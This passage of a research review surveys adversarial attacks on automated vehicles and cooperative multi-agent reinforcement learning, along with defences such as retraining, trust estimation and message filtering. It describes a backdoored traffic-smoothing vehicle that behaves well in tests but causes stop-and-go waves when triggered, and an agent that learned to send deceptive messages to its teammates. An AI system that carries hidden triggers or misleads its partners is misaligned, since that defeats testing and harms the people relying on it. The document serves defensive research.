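These tests included only attacks, so the success rate doesn't measure false alarms. The normal ranges come from steady simulated traffic, in which nobody cuts in or brakes for an animal, so a driver who did either might set off the trigger. The design also assumes that the recovery controller ultimately sets the car's speed, which may not be true if an intruder controls the commands.

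A simpler defence is to brake. *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ben Othmane, Konapalli and Mareedu, 2026) shows that the filter that smooths a car's speed readings tolerates false values only up to a limit. The paper's controller therefore switches to emergency braking when an intrusion detector raises an alarm, and the paper proves that this can help prevent collisions if the detector is accurate and fast enough. But every alarm, true or false, makes a car brake hard, as an attacking car might, and in dense traffic that can start a wave of braking. The defence might even help an intruder who only wanted to cause congestion.

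*Secure Control of Connected and Autonomous Electrified Vehicles Under Adversarial Cyber-Attacks* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a defender that protects the second car in a platoon, a line of vehicles that drive together, against many combinations of false signals. The attacks do not adapt to the defender, so the defence may fail against an attacker that does.

### Vehicles that learn to disturb others

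In a few studies, the disturbing vehicle is itself trained by reinforcement learning. *Stop-and-Go* describes the closest case to a malicious agent in this report's sense, an automated vehicle that has learned to reduce congestion but also contains a backdoor, a hidden response to particular traffic conditions. When those conditions occur, the vehicle speeds up and slows down in a way that creates the waves it normally prevents. The researchers tested this on one-lane and two-lane circuits. The backdoor is troubling because the vehicle would behave well in any test that did not include those conditions.

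Other work trains hostile vehicles to cause crashes, mainly to make automated driving safer. Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to find manoeuvres that make other vehicles crash, so developers can identify weaknesses before the cars reach the road. In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the surrounding vehicles on a simulated highway learn to provoke failures. A driving policy trained among them did better than one trained among vehicles that followed fixed rules.

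A partly hostile opponent may be better to train against than a fully hostile one. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2019) found that an adversary whose goals conflicted only partly with the driver's produced more meaningful disturbances. The policy trained against it drove more efficiently and had fewer collisions than policies from ordinary reinforcement learning. One plausible reason is that a fully hostile opponent creates situations no driver could escape, and a learner gains little from practising those.

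## Trained adversaries inside teams of learning agents

A driving policy usually stops learning once it goes into use. It reacts well to situations like those in training, where its partners mostly cooperated. An adversary can search by trial and error for situations where it reacts badly.

The adversary can influence other agents through the actions they observe and the messages it sends them. In both cases the harm depends on how the victims react, whereas a malicious vehicle in Csömör takes up road space even if everyone ignores it.

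The experiments below test attacks on single driving agents or small teams, and the largest traffic test has up to 20 vehicles. None measures delay across a road network. *Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies learning vehicles across a network but leaves adversarial attacks to future work.

### One agent that misleads its teammates

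Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, trained one member of a cooperative team to make the whole team fail. The other members' policies were fixed, and the adversary knew neither their inner workings nor their rewards. During training it had information about the whole situation, but in the tests it had only its own observations. It maximises

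reward = damage to the team + λ × influence on the other members

Influence is high when the other members become likely to take certain harmful actions. A second learning agent, used only in training, picks a target action for each victim. It looks for combinations of actions that make the team fail together, because one bad action may do little harm if the rest of the team can make up for it. It also learns to choose targets that the adversary can bring about. The weight λ balances the two terms, and raising it helps only up to a point.

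The influence has to run from the adversary to the victims. Mutual information, a common measure, captures how well one agent's actions predict another's, but an adversary can raise it just by adapting to its teammates, which does them no harm. When Li and colleagues used this measure, the attack was often weaker than one without an influence term.

The tests covered 12 simulated tasks. Six were battles in the video game StarCraft II, and in the other six, several agents each controlled some joints of a simulated body that had to move as fast as possible. With control of one agent, the method did more damage than four rival attacks in 10 of the 12 tasks. In a battle of ten units against 11, the adversary's movements split its team, so that some units met the enemy while others were still on their way. The team also spread its fire over many targets instead of destroying them one at a time.

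A further test used ten small physical robots that had learned in simulation to gather in one place. Under the rival attacks, the adversary moved away and the other nine gathered as usual. Under the new attack, one of the nine joined the adversary instead. Over ten trials, the robots ended up significantly further apart than under any rival attack, but the effect was modest, since most of the team still gathered.

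Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that a team with an adversary in it may fail simply because it has lost a member. In their own experiments, making one agent act at random caused many more failures. The StarCraft battle partly supports this objection, because the adversary also walked up to the enemy and got itself killed, which weakens a team without misleading anyone. But the rival attacks also deprived the team of a member and mostly did less damage, and the robot that followed the adversary was clearly misled. Putting an idle or random agent in the adversary's place would show how much of the damage comes from losing a member and how much from misleading the others.

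### Teams that allow for a hostile member

A team that can cope with losing a member is harder to hurt in either way. To train this ability, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, make a team learn to win while they deliberately disrupt its cooperation. At the start of each practice game, they split the team at random into two groups and hide each group from the other. They also occasionally replace the smaller group's actions with ones as unrelated as possible to what the larger group is doing.

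On two StarCraft maps, teams trained this way won 88 percent of their games with one randomly chosen ally disabled, while teams trained with most other methods did much worse with allies missing. Teams trained against one attack often resisted it but failed when the researchers disrupted their cooperation instead. Hiding information during training also worked better than distorting it. On one of the two maps, replacing blank observations with the most misleading false ones during training lowered the win rate with a missing ally from 88 to 39 percent.

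The method doesn't seem to hurt performance much when nobody attacks. In a more random version of the game, its teams won more often without an attack than teams trained by the other methods. On a map with five allies, however, disrupting one agent at a time during training worked best, and disrupting more made it harder to learn a good policy. A disabled ally is also an easier test than a hostile one, because it doesn't target the team's weak points.

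*Learning to Contest* (2026) tests a team of six against free-riders that learn to exploit it. The free-riders are selfish rather than malicious. Their advantage over the team, on a scale where values near 1 mean they gain little, was 1.8 to 2.2 when the team had trained against a fixed opponent and about 1.2 to 1.5 when it had trained against one that learned. The exact training scheme made hardly any difference. A lone free-rider was harder to resist than a group, because several free-riders leave less cooperation for each of them to exploit. This effect would not protect the team against a malicious group, which doesn't need to gain anything.

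Both defences assume that training reveals what a hostile member might do. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) proves that experience alone can't guarantee this. In its model, a central planner announces an action for every agent, but some unknown agents may secretly do something else. The planner observes only its own plan and the results. It looks for a plan that earns as much as possible even when the compromised agents behave in the most damaging way.

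Suppose a team chooses plan A or plan B each day, and either plan earns 1 point if everyone cooperates. One member is compromised and can ruin either only plan A or only plan B. As long as that member cooperates, the team earns a point every day and learns nothing about which plan is vulnerable. Over 1,000 days, whatever rule the team follows, in at least one of these two cases it will choose the vulnerable plan at least 500 times on average, while still earning all 1,000 points.

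Sun and Wang call the amount by which a policy falls short of the best worst-case result its security regret, and split it into two parts:

security regret = shortfall under the attack that actually happened + response gap

The response gap is the difference between the damage the attacker did and the damage it could have done. In the example, the shortfall is zero and all the risk comes from the response gap, which the team can't observe. Sun and Wang present a learning method that shrinks the average shortfall towards zero without identifying the compromised agents. The guarantee weakens as the number of possible joint plans grows, and ten vehicles with three routes each have 59,049 such plans.

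The team gains nothing by choosing its plan at random if the compromised agents learn the plan before they act. But randomising can be essential if they have to act without knowing it, just as a malicious fleet at the bottleneck could do more harm by choosing at random than by following a fixed plan.

### Hostile vehicles around a trained driver

In the driving studies, the adversaries are usually other vehicles and not members of the victim's team. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* first trains a driving agent among vehicles that follow fixed rules on a four-lane highway. It then trains the surrounding vehicles against that agent with this reward:

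| Outcome | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|
| Only the victim crashes | 1 |
| Both crash | 0.5 |
| Neither crashes | 0 |
| Only the adversary crashes | −1 |

The adversary gives some weight to its own safety, so it is disruptive rather than malicious. The victim received less reward among these vehicles than among the rule-based ones. The experiment covers one victim and its crashes. The paper leaves training several adversaries together to future work.

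Peng and colleagues trained outside adversaries that have no stake in the victims' task and don't know the victims' rewards. The adversaries receive a reward when the victims fail, either by suffering damage or by taking too long. Since the outcome is known only at the end of a run, a neural network learns to divide the final reward among the earlier steps, based on the little that the adversaries can observe. On one StarCraft map, dividing the reward this way cut training from 18 million to 2 million games.

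The researchers also tested the method in two driving scenarios, each with two further vehicles:

| Scenario | Victims | Adversaries | Success without attack | Success under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 3 | 3 | 100% | 12% |
| Intersection | 1 | 3 | 72% | 28% |

These losses are severe, but the adversaries made up three of the eight vehicles on the highway and three of the six at the intersection. By contrast, the compromised cars that braked at random on a simulated interstate made up only 1 to 4 percent of traffic. Larger groups of outsiders did more damage in StarCraft, so the driving results are weak evidence of what one hostile vehicle among hundreds could do. The driving results also cover only failed tasks, not delays to others on the road.

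### What retraining costs

The obvious defence is to retrain the victims with the adversaries present. Peng and colleagues tried this in StarCraft against three adversaries with fixed policies. They also tested CAMP, which uses random noise, and PATROL, which treats retraining as a game and looks for a balance between resisting attacks and doing the original task.

| Defence | Test | Success under attack, before and after | Success without attack, before and after |
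|---|---|---|---|
| Simple retraining | StarCraft, three adversaries | 0% → 80% | 95% → 35% |
| PATROL | StarCraft, one against one | 4% → 82% | 100% → 98% |
| CAMP | StarCraft, one against one | 4% → 6% | 100% → 100% |
| CAMP | Intersection | 28% → 44% | 72% → 82% |

Simple retraining made the team resistant to the attack but bad at its ordinary task. By these figures, it is worthwhile only if adversaries turn up in more than about 43 percent of games, while PATROL is worthwhile above about 2.5 percent. But PATROL's success rate fell to 38 percent when the researchers changed the number of adversaries and retrained them. It was also designed for contests between two opponents, and traffic is not such a contest.

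Peng and colleagues conclude that existing defences don't stop their attack. The intersection result is somewhat better than this conclusion suggests, because CAMP raised the success rate both with and without adversaries. The figures are given without ranges, so part of the improvement may be due to chance.

Retraining a single driving agent against hostile vehicles need not make it worse in ordinary traffic. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) compares several ways of choosing the traffic an agent practises in. In tests without hostile vehicles, an agent that had practised only with recorded traffic crashed in 18.7 percent of runs. Practice with hostile vehicles reduced this to 16.0 percent, and leaving out situations that no driver could escape reduced it to 14.8 percent. Also choosing the situations from which the agent had most to learn gave the lowest rate, 11.8 percent.

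The choice of adversary in training can greatly affect how an agent later drives. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) compares two agents in normal traffic after training with different generators of hostile situations. Their collision rates were similar, but one completed 77 percent of its route on average, while the other completed 67 percent and drove about 22 percent slower. On a busy road, such caution would delay the drivers behind, and a test of a single agent doesn't measure that delay.

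These results suggest that the heavy loss in StarCraft came from how the team retrained. It practised against the same three adversaries and may have forgotten how to play without them. Training on varied, solvable hostile situations seems to avoid this, although driving in recorded traffic is a different task from winning a battle as a team.

Retrained agents still fail often under attack. In *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), an agent crashed in 19 percent of runs with recorded traffic and in 32 percent against the kind of adversary it had trained with. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) limit how much an attack can disturb the driving policy during training. They report a success rate at least 27.9 percent higher than earlier methods. Both results are for a single agent.

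### A selfish agent that learned to deceive

An adversary that can send messages can harm other agents without physically obstructing them. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) showed in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can learn to send misleading messages even if its objective has no term for other agents.

The researchers first trained a team to cooperate on a grid, with each agent passing encoded observations to its neighbours. In two of the three tasks, six agents earned points for entering cells that no agent had visited, anywhere on the grid in one task and only in its right half in the other. In the third, 16 agents had to reach their own destinations without getting in each other's way. The researchers then replaced one agent with a selfish one and kept the other agents' policies fixed. During training, the learning algorithm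 could trace how changing the selfish agent's messages altered the others' actions, and through them the selfish agent's reward.

The table gives the average score of the cooperative agents.

| Task | Everyone cooperates | Selfish agent can't send messages | Selfish agent sends messages | Team retrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering the whole grid | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Covering the right half | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
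| Reaching destinations | 29.1 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |

A silent selfish agent lowered the other agents' scores by 4 to 13 percent. When it could send messages, the loss rose to about a third in the covering tasks and 69 percent in the third task, and the selfish agent's own score was 112 to 229 percent higher than when it was silent. The team has lost a cooperative member whether or not the selfish agent sends messages, so this comparison isolates the effect of communication better than the tests of minority influence isolate the effect of actions.

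Blumenkamp and Prorok checked what the messages contained by training a separate network to turn them back into observations. The cooperative agents' messages matched what they had observed, but the selfish agent's did not, and gave the others a false picture of which cells the team had covered. This presumably left more unvisited cells for the selfish agent.

The deception appeared only when agents competed for something. In a test where the selfish agent and the team had separate areas, the selfish agent's messages made no difference. Drivers compete for road space, so a fleet that shares traffic information with other vehicles could have a similar incentive to deceive them. No one has tested this on a road network.

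When the team retrained with the selfish agent present, it recovered most of its loss, and the selfish agent scored even lower than it had without messages. The experiment ended before the selfish agent could adapt in turn. It also doesn't show how well the retrained team would work with an honest newcomer. A team that has learned to distrust one member's messages might ignore good information from a replacement.

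### Altered messages at a traffic junction

Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, study an outsider who alters messages between honest agents. Their test environments include two simplified traffic junctions, a small one with a single intersection and up to five vehicles, and a large one with four intersections and up to 20. Each vehicle can only stop or go and sees only what is nearby, so it relies on messages to avoid collisions.

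The attacker has complete information about the vehicles' policies but alters messages to only one vehicle at a time. Standen and colleagues varied how often it attacks, from about a quarter to three quarters of all steps. They also compared vehicles that share their full observations with vehicles that choose among four messages whose meanings they learned in training.

| Communication | Junction | Collisions without attack | Collisions under the worst attack |
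|---|---|---|---|
| Full observations | Small | 0.01 | 1.64 |
| Full observations | Large | 0.14 | 22.0 |
| Learned messages | Small | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Learned messages | Large | 0.16 | 0.67 |

With full observations, altering one vehicle's messages at a time raised collisions at a junction from almost none to 22 per run. The attacks rarely changed what the vehicles did at the large junction when they used the learned code, and collisions stayed below one per run.

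The harm an attack causes depends on when it changes a vehicle's action, not just on whether it does. At the large junction with shared observations, one attack changed the victim's action at every step it targeted, yet collisions rose only from 0.14 to at most 0.17. The more harmful attacks were better timed. A vehicle that stops on a clear road loses a little time, while one that drives on at the wrong moment causes a collision.

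Altering messages sometimes improved performance. In a navigation game, three agents had to find a common destination. When they communicated in a learned code, an average of 1.85 agents reached it without an attack, compared with 2.43 under one attack that altered messages in about a quarter of the steps. When they shared full observations, light attacks raised the average from 2.70 to as much as 2.89.

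The attack shouldn't improve a well-trained team's performance. It uses each agent's own estimates of how good its actions are to try to make the agent take a worse one. If the estimates were accurate, the agent's original choice would be the best available, and changing it could only do harm. When the team does better under attack, some of the estimates must be wrong. Standen and colleagues suggest that the agents had settled on a way of working together that no small change improves, although a better one exists. For example, agents that have learned to wait too long for each other might find the destination sooner if a false message gets one of them moving.

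The researchers conclude that the evidence does not support their assumption that the team was well trained. This also affects how to read the other results. An attack may do little harm because the team is robust or because the attack relies on bad estimates of which actions are harmful. A badly trained team may also be easier to disrupt than a well-trained one.

### Checking what other agents report

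The simplest protection against false messages is to ignore all messages, but this can lower performance. Cooperative teams that Blumenkamp and Prorok trained without communication scored 6 percent less than communicating teams when covering the whole grid, 26 percent less when covering half of it and 23 percent less when reaching destinations. In all three tasks, they still did better than the teams that acted on the selfish agent's messages.

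A filter is meant to keep the benefit of communication while giving less weight to messages that don't fit the other evidence. Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok proposed one in 2020 (cited in *Towards High Semantic Fidelity*, 2026) that uses Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts a value from related ones and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. The most useful messages are often surprising, so any such filter risks discounting them. For example, if only one vehicle can see a car approaching from behind a building, no other message will support its warning.

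The learned code at the traffic junction allows a simpler check. Its four messages are pairs of numbers at least 2 units apart, and the attacker could move a message by no more than 1 unit. A receiver that rounded every message to the nearest valid one would therefore undo almost any such change, without affecting performance when nobody attacks. An attacker who could replace one valid message with another would get past this check. The code itself lowers performance in some tasks. In the navigation game without attacks, 1.85 agents reached the destination with the code, compared with 2.70 with full observations, although at the junctions the code caused hardly any extra collisions.

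Two studies apply similar ideas to highway merging. *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* (2025) trains vehicles together with an adversary that inserts errors into their observations. The vehicles learn to spot readings that don't fit recent ones and to reconstruct the likely true values.

In *Trust-MARL* (2025), each vehicle estimates how far it can trust its neighbours and merges less aggressively when they behave unpredictably. In the most demanding scenario with only AVs on the road, 2.5 percent of merges led to a collision, compared with 4 percent for learning vehicles that didn't cooperate and 5.2 percent for vehicles with fixed rules. Allowing for unreliable neighbours therefore doesn't seem to reduce safety when nobody is hostile. However, the drivers in these tests differed at random, whereas a trained adversary might behave predictably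 until its neighbours trusted it.

Sun and Wang point out that filtering also does nothing to stop harm that an agent causes through its actions. A vehicle could report its position and plans truthfully and still block the junction.
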